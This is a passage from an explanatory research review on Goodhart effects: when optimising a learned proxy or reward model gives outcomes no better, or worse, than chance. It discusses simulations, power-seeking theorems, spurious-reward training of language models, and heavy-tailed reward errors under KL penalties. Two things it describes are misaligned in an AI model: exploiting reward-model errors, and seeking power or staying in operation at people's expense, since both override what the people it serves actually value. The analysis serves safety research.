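Heitzig and Dima did vary the size of the error in a second model, where the agent shops for a household. Instead of learning from a ranking, the agent starts with imprecise estimates of how much the household values each good, then decides what share of a fixed budget to spend on each. True utility is the sum of *c<sub>j</sub>* log *f<sub>j</sub>* over all goods, where *c<sub>j</sub>* is the value of good *j* and *f<sub>j</sub>* is its share of the budget. Each extra pound spent on a good therefore adds less utility than the one before, and spending nothing on a good the household values is infinitely bad.

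The best plan is to spend in proportion to the values. An agent with wrong estimates spends in proportion to its estimates. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the right share for good *j*, *q<sub>j</sub>* is the share that the agent chooses and *C* is the sum of the true values, the regret is

$$C\sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. It is zero when the two sets match and positive otherwise. In one of Heitzig and Dima's examples, two goods have true values of 3 and 6, so the household should spend a third of its money on the first. The agent's estimates are 0.2 and 1.2, so it spends only a seventh. The regret is 3 log(7/3) + 6 log(7/9), or about 1.03. The regret would have been zero if the agent had underestimated both values but got their ratio right.

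The formula also shows why forgetting a value is so harmful. As the agent's estimate for one good approaches zero, so does that good's share of the budget, and the regret grows without limit. Overestimating a good does harm too, because the extra money comes out of the budget for everything else.

To find the average regret, Heitzig and Dima drew the true values and the errors at random. An error parameter σ of 1 means that a typical estimate is off by a factor of 2.7, and a σ of 3 means a factor of 20. For *k* goods, the average regret is approximately

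$$k\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\cdot e^{\eta^2/2},$$

where η measures how unequal the true values are. On this formula, tripling the error multiplies the regret by nine, but the approximation is good only for small errors and many goods, so it is a poor guide at σ = 3.

Regret compares the agent with one that knows the household's values perfectly, and every imperfect proxy does worse than that agent. Heitzig and Dima therefore tested whether a higher proxy value at least indicates a better budget. They drew budgets at random, ranked them by estimated utility, and averaged the true utility at each rank over many simulated households.

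With σ = 1, the average true utility rose all the way to the top of the proxy's ranking. It was about −50 for the budget 200th from the bottom and about −37 for the budget ranked highest. With σ = 3, it rose until about the 950th of 1,000 budgets and then dropped sharply over the last 50, so a household would have done better with the 950th budget than with the top one.

This is a Goodhart effect, but it isn't evidence that the proxy's top-ranked budget was worse than chance. Heitzig and Dima compare the top 50 budgets with those just below them, and they don't report whether the top one fell below the average random budget. The curves are also averages, and even at σ = 1, where the curves show no Goodhart effect, some households do badly with the budget their agent ranks highest.

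The drop was larger when the errors were larger, when there were fewer goods and when the goods had similar true values. Heitzig and Dima suspect that the number of goods matters because random budgets over many goods are nearly all mediocre, which leaves no extreme ones for the proxy to select. If so, a test on random outcomes can miss a Goodhart effect that a more thorough search would produce. The drop also depends on the agent using its estimates without correcting for their errors. In toy cases described in the AI Safety Camp's *AISC team report*, an agent with correct beliefs about its own errors avoids the drop.

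In this model, an agent with a bad proxy could still rule out terrible budgets, even when it couldn't find the best one. The budgets that the proxy rated lowest spent almost nothing on some good, which is bad for nearly any household, while the best budgets differed from one household to the next. In the ranking simulation, the worst states are no easier to identify than the best, because reversing the sign of every coefficient turns the best state into the worst, and both versions are equally likely.

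### Walking uphill on a neural network

In both of these models, the agent picks from a list of random outcomes. Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen looked at a program that instead starts from a random outcome and improves it step by step. They wanted to know whether this way of searching does more damage than picking from a list.

The test used a small neural network with ten inputs between 0 and 1 as the true utility function. The researchers first trained it on 1,023 points of random data, because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy learned them very easily. The proxy was a second network of the same shape, trained on the true utility of 50 random points. These values gave it better information than a ranking would.

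They then drew a million random points and recorded the proxy value and true utility of each. Next, they moved the points uphill on the proxy with 50 steps of gradient search, each of which changes all ten inputs slightly in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest. Finally, they compared the true utility of random points and points reached by climbing when both had nearly the same proxy value, such as 0.8.

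Averaged over ten repetitions, the random points did better than the points found by climbing at almost every proxy value. This makes sense if the proxy's errors form false hills. Climbing can reach the top of a false hill from anywhere on its slopes, while a random draw has to land on the top directly. As a check, Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen replaced the climbing with drawing 100 random points and keeping the one with the highest proxy value. As expected, points chosen this way were as good as other random points with the same proxy value.

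The comparison holds the proxy value fixed, which limits what it shows about chance. The experiment found that a given proxy value corresponds to lower true utility when a program reached it by climbing, but it did not find that climbing made points worse than they were at the start. Climbing takes most points to higher proxy values, which may still mean higher true utility.

Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen then trained a new proxy to match the gradient of the true utility at the 50 points, rather than its value. The gradient is how fast true utility changes as each input changes. The result reversed, and points reached by climbing now had higher true utility than random points with the same proxy value.

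One explanation is that the program follows the proxy's slopes, so they need to be right, and the second proxy learned the slopes directly. But the second proxy also got more data. Each point has one utility but ten slopes, so 50 points supplied 500 numbers instead of 50. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and a fair test would have given the first proxy 500 points.

Related work suggests that derivatives are useful to a learner in general. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method for training a network to match both a function's values and its derivatives. According to *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020), experiments with this method gave smaller errors on new data than standard training, especially when data was scarce. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen matched the derivatives alone, so those experiments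 only indirectly support their result.

A person who ranks outcomes gives only their order, not their utilities or the slope of the utility function. The closest she could come to giving a slope is to compare two outcomes that differ slightly in one feature, such as two flats that are identical except for five minutes of commuting. Her comparison would show whether utility rises or falls with that feature, but not how steeply.

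### Preferences that nobody has

None of these experiments involved people. The 25% figure from the ranking simulation applies to random polynomials. A proxy fitted to a real person's ranking might pick terrible outcomes more or less often, depending on how people's preferences differ from random polynomials.

People should be easier to learn from in one respect, because some of their preferences are known in advance. A market researcher already knows that customers prefer a lower price, and a doctor knows that patients prefer to live longer. A fitting method can include this knowledge, as UTA does. The agent in the simulation had no such knowledge, because a random polynomial rises and falls regardless of what its quantities mean. In the one-quantity example, the person who hated the centre liked both 0.8 and −0.8. If the agent had known that more is always better, it would never have chosen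 the centre over 0.8.

In another respect, the ranking simulation made the agent's task easier. The agent had all five quantities that mattered and the exact product, and it searched among polynomials of the right degree. A real proxy can leave out something that matters, as the flat-hunter's left out windows, but the simulation didn't test that kind of error.

The results also depend on choices the experimenters made for convenience. In the shopping model, the Goodhart effect appeared or disappeared depending on one parameter, and in the neural-network experiment it changed sign depending on the training target. Manheim (2019) wrote code for a similar experiment, using random polynomials in two variables and 50 data points, but couldn't work out how to show anything useful with it. He suspected that simulations of this kind may not support clear conclusions, though he admitted that this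 view also gave him an excuse for giving up.

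## What would a random function choose, and is that the right baseline?

Heitzig and Dima assumed that an agent maximising a random function would land in the worst fifth of outcomes 20% of the time. This is true of only some kinds of random function, and probably not of those in their own simulation. We need to decide how the random agent chooses before we can call a proxy worse than chance.

### Four kinds of chance

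The simplest baseline is a coin flip on each comparison, which gets 50% pairwise accuracy. A proxy that beats it contains some information about the person's preferences on typical pairs. This baseline doesn't test the maximiser, because coin flips don't pick an outcome. Often no utility function fits the flips. With three flats, 2 of the 8 possible results are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

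A second baseline is an outcome drawn at random, such as a listing the flat-hunter picks without looking or one ordinary output of a language model. Comparing the proxy's choice with this baseline shows whether the proxy helps at all. The result depends on the distribution being sampled, since a random pick from mostly terrible flats is easy to beat.

Maximising a random function is a more demanding baseline. A program picks random weights for size and commute, without asking the flat-hunter anything, then chooses the listing with the highest score. This involves as much searching as maximising the learned proxy but uses no information about her, so comparing the two separates the effect of her ranking from the effect of searching.

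Finally, the flat-hunter could stay where she lives now. Comparing the proxy's choice with the status quo, or with a policy chosen without information about her preferences, tests whether using the proxy improves on what would have happened anyway. Zilberstein and colleagues used the current US rules for allocating donor hearts as this kind of baseline. The status quo is often much better than a random outcome because people have already put work into it. Heart allocation rules drawn at random, for example, would probably be disastrous.

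### When a random function amounts to a uniform draw

Suppose a random function gives *N* outcomes values with no ties. Suppose also that it treats all outcomes alike, meaning that swapping the values of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function. Drawing every value independently from the same distribution has this property.

Take any two outcomes, *x* and *y*. Swapping their values turns each function that has *x* as its maximiser into an equally likely function that has *y* as its maximiser. So *x* and *y* are equally likely to be chosen. This holds for every pair, and the *N* probabilities add up to 1, so each is 1/*N*. The worst fifth by true utility contains *N*/5 outcomes, and the random function carries no information about which ones they are. Its maximiser therefore lands there with probability

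$$\frac{N}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{N} = 20\%.$$

The same argument applies to best-of-*n*. If the function treats all draws alike, the chosen outcome has the same average true utility for every *n*.

Most random functions that someone would actually write down are more likely to choose some outcomes than others. A weighted sum of size and commute has no peak in the middle, so the listing it scores highest is always on the outer edge of the scatter. If the 2,000 listings were spread evenly over a rectangle of sizes and commutes, only about 20 of them could score highest, whatever the weights. A random weighted sum would therefore never give the flat-hunter an ordinary flat, whereas a listing drawn at random would almost always be ordinary.

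### High stakes, unknown direction

A more serious problem arises when the random function comes from the same family as true utility. For example, a person has ten changes she could make to her life. Five are big, such as moving abroad, and five are small, such as buying new curtains. She is equally likely to like or dislike each one, independently of the rest. Her utility for every big change is larger in absolute value than her utility for any small one.

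Now draw a random function of the same kind, with the same changes being big and new coin flips for the signs. It picks a big change unless it gives all five a negative sign, which happens once in 32 draws. But big changes are also the ones most likely to be terrible for her:

| Big changes she dislikes | Probability | Big changes among her worst two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/32 | 0 |
| One | 5/32 | 1 |
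| Two or more | 26/32 | 2 |

On average, 57/32 of her worst two outcomes are big changes, or about 1.78. Each big change is therefore among the worst two 35.6% of the time, and each small one only 4.4% of the time. The random function's choice is among the worst two with probability

$$\frac{31}{32}\times 0.356 + \frac{1}{32}\times 0.044 \approx 35\%.$$

The random function picks one of the two worst outcomes 35% of the time and, by symmetry, one of the two best equally often, because it reflects which outcomes matter but not whether they are good. A uniform draw would pick from each pair 20% of the time. The average true utility is zero in both cases.

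The polynomials in Heitzig and Dima's simulation have the same structure. Every function there falls to zero at the edges of the box, so both true utility and a random polynomial of the same kind have large positive or negative values near the centre. The following figures are rough calculations from their formula, not results they report. At the states a random polynomial would tend to choose, true utility has a typical size of about 0.35. True utility is below about −0.09 in the worst fifth of all states and above about 0.19 in the best tenth. If true utility at the chosen state is roughly normally distributed, the choice falls in the worst fifth about 40% of the time and in the best tenth about 30%.

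The learned proxy chose excellent states about 25% of the time and terrible states about 25% of the time. Compared with a random polynomial, it chose excellent states no more often and terrible ones less often. This difference may not come from the ranking, because a fitted polynomial has at most 19 terms and might choose less extreme states than one with 1,024 terms.

Any chooser without information, including every kind of random function, has exactly a 50% chance of picking an outcome in the top half, because reversing all the signs in a person's true utility gives an equally likely person with the opposite ranking. The learned proxy picked from the top half in about half of the runs. With 100 runs the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the ranking may have helped somewhat, but this result isn't evidence that it did. The share of choices in the bottom 100 would be a useful check,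 since without information it should equal the share in the top 100, but Heitzig and Dima don't report it.

### Random functions and keeping options open

When an agent acts in several steps, a random utility function can strongly favour some actions even if every final outcome is equally likely to be ranked best. Suppose one first move leads to a dead end and another leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three other end states. Each of the four end states is best under a quarter of random functions, so the junction is the better first move under 75% of them. An agent that picks its first move by coin flip goes to the junction 50% of the time.

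*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) proves a general result of this kind. It considers all the ways of shuffling any reward function's values among the states, so it doesn't need to assume a particular distribution over functions. If one action gives the agent strictly more choices than another, it is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions, counting ties. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states to pair each version in which the action with fewer choices is strictly better with a version in which the action with more choices is strictly better.

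*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the theorem's precise condition for one action to leave "more choices" than another. The possibilities after the first action must contain a copy of the possibilities after the second, and the agent must not be able to reach either set of states by a different action. Having a larger number of options isn't enough if the two sets have different structures.

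Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened the "at least half" bound, raising it to three quarters in a small example with one dead end. The bound increases with the number of copies, and they suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

These theorems show that most random functions would lead an agent to stay in operation and keep its options open, so this behaviour gives no evidence that the agent has learned anyone's preferences. They also matter for the choice of baseline because an agent that maximises a random function can behave very differently from one that acts at random or does nothing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, describes the tendency to keep options open as seeking power over the environment.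 If the agent does this by taking resources that people need, maximising a random function could be much worse for them than a random action.

The theorems count shuffled reward functions, but a learned proxy is not a random shuffle, because even a poor ranking makes some functions much more likely than others. How often real training produces functions that favour keeping options open is an empirical question.

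### Random rewards that improved a model

A random baseline has changed how researchers interpret training results. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a mathematics question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the program with a coin flip, so each answer had a 50% chance of getting a reward of 1, whether or not it was correct.

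They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which it initially scored 49.4%:

| Reward | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Most common answer among 64 samples | +27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | +24.1 |
| Coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, as the prompt asks | +13.8 |

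The run with correct rewards gained 29.1 points, and the coin-flip run gained 21.4 without any information about which answers are right. The 7.7-point difference is a better first estimate of what correct rewards added than the full 29.1, though it may be too low if the easiest gains are available under any reward.

The gains depended heavily on the model. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others even for the Qwen model. The other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

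A random function in the earlier sense gives each answer a fixed score, so some answers score higher than others. The coin-flip reward can give the same answer 1 on one occasion and 0 on the next, and every answer has the same average reward. If the model improves, the cause must therefore be the model, the questions or the training procedure.

Researchers disagree about which of these matters most. If most of the rewarded answers were already correct, then most of the penalised ones were too, so that can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues propose that the training algorithm amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. The algorithm limits how much each update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word), commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with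 probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, while a token at 0.5 has an upper limit of 0.6. Random updates would therefore tend to favour tokens that are already very likely.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in its answers, although the model cannot run it. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Before training, its accuracy was 60.9% with code and about 28% without. Making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training, but the same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6 points.

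Wu and colleagues think the model had mostly memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could do this on a newer benchmark. Wu and colleagues also generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement on them. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, identified a circuit in the model that they believe retrieves memorised answers after training on spurious rewards.

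Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, the upper limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and removing it often improved the results. They also found gains in a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs. They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are correct. But in their formula, the average damage equals the full push that correct rewards would have given correct answers. This can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve. The Llama result doesn't rule out memorisation either, since they note signs of contamination in the models used to produce it.

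The newest account focuses on the state of the model before it is trained on random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an OLMo model, one saved at the end of general pretraining and the other slightly later, after some training on more specialised data. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each of two sets of answers. The earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points with one set and 2.9 with the other, while the later version gained 4.5 and 13.7. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation.

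Mao and colleagues also report that the later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%. The average gain is the fair baseline for random rewards, because finding the best of 16 random runs requires checking their answers, which brings back the information that the random rewards left out.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and limits on updates.

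Using the untrained model as the baseline is also difficult, because its score depends on how it is prompted. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over its default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that removing the standard chat format also raised the starting score substantially, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a good prompt, which requires no training.

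### Which baseline to report

The baseline should match the claim:

- **The proxy predicts the person's preferences.** Compare its pairwise accuracy with coin flips on the same pairs.
- **Choosing with the proxy is better than not choosing.** Compare its maximiser with random draws from the same set of outcomes, and report how often each lands among the best and the worst as well as the averages.
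- **The person's ranking improved the choice, or made it worse.** Shuffle the ranking, fit a function to it by the same method, and maximise that function over the same outcomes. Repeating this many times shows what the features, the fitting rule and the search do by themselves. For a trained model, the equivalent is several runs with random rewards, averaged, on more than one model family.
- **People should start using the proxy.** Compare it with what they do now, or with the untrained model under its best cheap prompt.

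A function fitted to a shuffled ranking is the right baseline for a claim that a learned function is worse than a random one. In the polynomial simulation, this would mean shuffling each person's 20 example states before fitting, which would take about one extra line of code.

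## When does a proxy that predicts well still pick no better than chance?

A proxy's pairwise accuracy can predict the quality of its top choice very well or not at all, depending on how large its rarest errors are and whether they fall on good or bad outcomes. Chance here means picking at random from the available outcomes.

### The favourable case

Suppose that true utility and the proxy are jointly normal. Each follows a bell curve, and a scatter plot of the two is an oval cloud. Their correlation *r* then determines both how well the proxy predicts and how well it chooses. Its pairwise accuracy is

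$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

and an outcome whose proxy value is *v* standard deviations above the mean has an expected true utility of *rv* standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 normal values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the proxy's favourite among 1,000 outcomes has an expected true utility of 3.24*r*:

| Correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Expected true utility of the choice | Percentile of that utility | Choice is in the best tenth | Choice is in the worst fifth |
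|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50th | 10% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.32 | 63rd | 17% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.62 | 95th | 65% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 2.59 | 99.5th | 98% | almost never |

Even the proxy with 53% accuracy clearly beats chance when choosing from 1,000 outcomes. It is hardly better than a coin flip on a single pair, but the outcome it picks from 1,000 has an extreme proxy value, where its small advantage has a larger effect.

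Searching more outcomes also helps, but slowly. The highest of a million normal values averages 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so with *r* = 0.5 the expected true utility of the proxy's choice rises from 1.62 to 2.43. Regret rises by the same amount, because the best available outcome improves twice as fast as the proxy's choice. Regret can therefore grow even while the proxy's choices are improving.

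In the ranking simulation by Heitzig and Dima, the proxy chose from the best tenth in about 25% of runs and from the worst fifth in about 25%. In the normal model, a proxy that chose from the best tenth that often (*r* would be about 0.19) would choose from the worst fifth only 7% of the time. The difference is far too large to be luck. The normal model assumes that true utility varies equally around its expected value at every proxy value, but in the simulation it varied most for the states with the highest proxy values.

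### 99.8% accuracy and the worst possible choice

The proxy that ranks the worst of 1,000 outcomes first and orders the rest correctly is 99.8% accurate, and its ranking correlates at 0.994 with the true one. It still picks the worst outcome, whereas a normal proxy with that correlation would almost always pick an excellent one.

How much the mistake matters depends on the number of draws. If a program uses best-of-*n* on these 1,000 outcomes, drawing with replacement, then with *n* = 16 the worst outcome is among the draws only 1.6% of the time, and the program's choice averages the 93rd percentile of true utility. The average peaks at about the 94th percentile with about 30 draws. With about 690 draws, the program picks the worst outcome half the time and an almost perfect one otherwise, so on average it does as well as a single random draw, and with more draws it does worse.

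If we know only that the proxy is 99.8% accurate, we can't tell whether the other 0.2% comes from harmless swaps between neighbouring outcomes or from one terrible outcome ranked first. To conclude anything about how good the choice is, we also need an assumption about how large the proxy's errors can be and how often large ones occur.

### Two ways to get a high score

The usual assumption is that the proxy equals true utility plus an error:

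$$V = U + X.$$

A very high proxy value can come from high true utility, a large error, or some of each. Which is most likely depends on the tails of the utility and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare in each.

Suppose the proxy is the sum of utility *U* and error *X*, which are independent standard normal variables, and an outcome has a proxy value of 10. A utility of 5 with an error of 5 is then about 72 billion times as likely as a utility of 0 with an error of 10, so a high proxy value implies high utility. If the likelihood of an error of size *x* instead falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/*x*<sup>4</sup>, a utility of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as a utility of 5 with an error of 5. A high proxy value then indicates a large error and hardly any utility.

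Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) turn this into two theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Both assume that error and true utility are independent and that true utility has a finite mean. In both, optimisation means keeping only the outcomes whose proxy value exceeds a threshold *t*, which then rises without limit.

- **Return to chance.** Average true utility goes back to its unselected average if the errors are heavy-tailed and true utility has a sufficiently lighter tail. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of exceeding *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. The theorem needs a slightly stronger property, which is that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The utility tail is light enough if, for some *p* > 1, *t<sup>p</sup>* Pr(*U* > *t*) / Pr(*X* > *t*) goes to zero.
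- **Unlimited improvement.** Average true utility rises without limit if true utility has no upper bound and Pr(*X* > *t* + 1) / Pr(*X* > *t*) goes to zero. Normal errors meet this condition.

Exponential errors fall between the two because their second ratio is constant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that if true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average rises at first as selection gets stricter, then levels off. If the average error is 0.1, it levels off at 0.90. Further selection at that point does no harm, but the proxy value carries no information about utility among the selected outcomes.

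They also study power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, and a case of this kind shows how well a proxy can predict before it fails. Let true utility again be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every error is at least 0.01, and the chance that it exceeds *x* is (0.01/*x*)<sup>3</sup>, so doubling *x* makes it eight times rarer. The proxy's correlation with true utility is 0.9996, and its pairwise accuracy is about 99.4%. Selecting for higher proxy values gives these averages:

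| Proxy value above | Share of outcomes selected | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| no threshold | all | 0.50 |
| 0.915 | 1 in 10 | 0.95 |
| 1.005 | 1 in 100 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560,000 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850 million | 0.53 |

This proxy would work very well for the flat-hunter, since the listing it scores highest out of 2,000 would have an average true utility of about 0.97. But a program that used it to search billions of outcomes would do barely better than chance.

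Within the selected group, outcomes with higher proxy values tend to be worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain this by a property of power laws. The larger the value an error has to exceed, the further it exceeds that value on average. An outcome with low utility needs a larger error to reach the selection threshold, so the low-utility outcomes that reach it tend to have proxy values further above it.

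As a rough guide for such errors, they warn against selecting a smaller share of outcomes than √(1/*r*² − 1). At a correlation of *r* = 0.99, that limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide is much too strict for normal errors, where even *r* = 0.1 allows selecting any share, however small.

A proxy with heavy-tailed errors can still give its highest scores to extremely good outcomes if true utility has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and utility has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and utility among the top outcomes approaches 1.

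### A penalty for straying from the base distribution

Developers who train a language model on a reward usually don't let it move freely towards high scores. They subtract a penalty for how far its outputs have moved from those of the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training then maximises

$$\text{average proxy value} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the original model},$$

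where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the proxy's errors are small near the base distribution, where it learned from examples.

With heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail. A model can reach any average proxy value with as small a KL divergence as we like. It does so by producing an output with an enormous score very rarely. Suppose an output of the original model has a proxy value above *t* with probability 1/*t*<sup>3</sup>, and compare two ways of raising the average by about 15:

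- Make 1% of outputs score above 1,000. The KL divergence is 0.15.
- Make one output in 100,000 score above a million. The KL divergence is 0.0003.

If the proxy's values were normally distributed with the same spread, the smallest KL divergence that could raise their average by 15 would be 150. In the heavy-tailed case, 99.999% of the outputs can stay the same, so average true utility hardly changes unless the rare outputs are extraordinarily good or bad. The theorem shows that when true utility is light-tailed, average reward can go to infinity while average true utility ends up no higher than the original model's.

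The penalty works as intended when errors are light-tailed and independent. If true utility also has no upper bound, weakening the penalty enough can raise the average true utility of the best policy under it above any level we choose.

The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies with high reward and low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow in ordinary training. A developer can also rule these policies out by capping the reward, but this is a drawback when the stakes themselves are heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, for instance, a trading program would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

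Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores from the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model and ambiguous on 30,000 strings of random tokens. They also searched for strings with very high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward at a KL divergence of about 13, so training for reward would have done little to promote this behavior.

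This is decent evidence that extreme errors were rare in those two models. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, and no search can cover all of the more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible strings. However, other researchers have found that optimising a reward model can lower true utility, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

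### When errors depend on utility

Independence means that the proxy's errors have the same distribution on terrible outcomes as on excellent ones. Most learned proxies probably don't meet this condition. The flat-hunter's proxy was nearly right about ordinary flats but badly wrong about the warehouse floor, because the features it used were extreme for the same reason that the place had no windows. A proxy learned from typical outcomes is likely to make its largest errors on strange ones, which are usually worse than typical ones.

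When the proxy's error depends on true utility, light tails no longer guarantee improvement. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility is standard normal and the proxy is exactly right except when utility lies between −1 and 1, where its error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. At high thresholds, nearly all the selected outcomes come from this middle band, because a large error is far more common than a very high utility. Kwa and colleagues report that the average true utility of selected outcomes approaches 0, the same as chance, as the threshold rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because outcomes at the top of the band need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. Selection therefore still beats chance in this example, but the improvement stops at 1.

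If the proxy instead makes these errors only when utility lies between −2 and −1, the same calculation gives a limit of −1, which is worse than a random draw, even though the errors are just as light-tailed and unbiased as before.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two settings. In the milder one, utility and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. Above a high threshold *m*, average true utility is approximately

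$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, this is 0.67*m* if utility and error are independent. It falls to 0.6*m* if *c* = 0.5 and rises to *m* if *c* = −0.5. Negative dependence helps because good outcomes then tend to get negative errors, so an outcome needs more utility to reach the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that utility varies more than error, but the formula needs only *a* + *c* > 0, so that the proxy correlates positively with true utility. Under that condition, the favourable case still holds when utility and error are dependent.

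The result is called benign because average utility keeps rising even as the correlation between proxy and utility among the selected outcomes shrinks to zero. A researcher who saw only the shrinking correlation might wrongly conclude that the proxy had stopped working.

In their other setting, true utility follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. Errors are larger on worse outcomes. If an outcome has utility *g*, the chance that its error exceeds *x* is

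$$e^{-g\left((x/\eta)^{b-1}-1\right)} \quad \text{for } x \ge \eta,$$

where η is the smallest possible error and *b* now sets how light the overall error tail is. Average true utility above a threshold *m* eventually shrinks like (η/*m*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>, so it goes to zero, the worst value there is.

The proxy can still predict very well. With η = 0.01 and *b* = 3, its pairwise accuracy is over 99%. Outcomes with proxy values above 10 have an average true utility of nearly 11, compared with 1 for a random draw. About one outcome in 6 million has a proxy value above 25, and such outcomes have an average true utility of about 0.002.

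Average utility falls faster here when the error tail is lighter, because a given large error then comes with even lower utility. The theorems with independent errors would suggest the opposite. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a more extreme case, where average utility falls without limit even though the errors have the same mean and variance at every level of utility. Only the thickness of the tail differs, and it is thickest for the worst outcomes. Comparing the mean and variance of the errors for good and bad outcomes would therefore not reveal the problem.

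El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system to show how such errors might arise. The system suggests content to a user 100 times, and her taste drifts towards what she has already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift because it gives her original taste, relative to past content, ten times its true weight. Across 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Yet the algorithm the proxy ranked highest had a true score of 986, while the best had 56,539. In the normal model, a correlation of 0.8 would lead to an excellent choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive, and they don't report the average score, so we can't tell whether the choice was better than a random one.

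### How small does the error have to be?

If the proxy is never wrong by more than *E* on any available outcome, the outcome it scores highest has a true utility at most 2*E* below the best available. This is because the proxy can score the chosen outcome at most *E* too high and the best one at most *E* too low. The bound needs no assumption about tails or independence. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the largest error is 0.05, the chosen outcome is at most 0.1 worse than the best. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves a bound for best-of-n that also grows with the largest error.

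Fitting methods can't usually provide this guarantee, because they minimise average error over examples, which can be small even when the error on a rare outcome is huge. Suppose one outcome in 10,000 is the worst possible, with a utility of 0, and the proxy gives it the maximum score of 1. If the proxy is exactly right about everything else, its average squared error is only 0.0001, a root-mean-square error of 0.01. Yet it scores the worst outcome as high as a perfect one and above all others.

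A cleverer way of choosing can't fully solve this. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves a limit for every method that chooses by sampling outputs and looking at their proxy scores. It depends on how well the base distribution covers the good outcomes. If the policy to be matched always produces one particular output, and the base model produces that output with probability *p*, the coverage coefficient *C* is 1/*p*. In general, it is the average of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, taken over the outputs of the policy to be matched. For any method and any *C* of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a true reward and a proxy with typical error ε for which

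$$\text{regret} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon.$$

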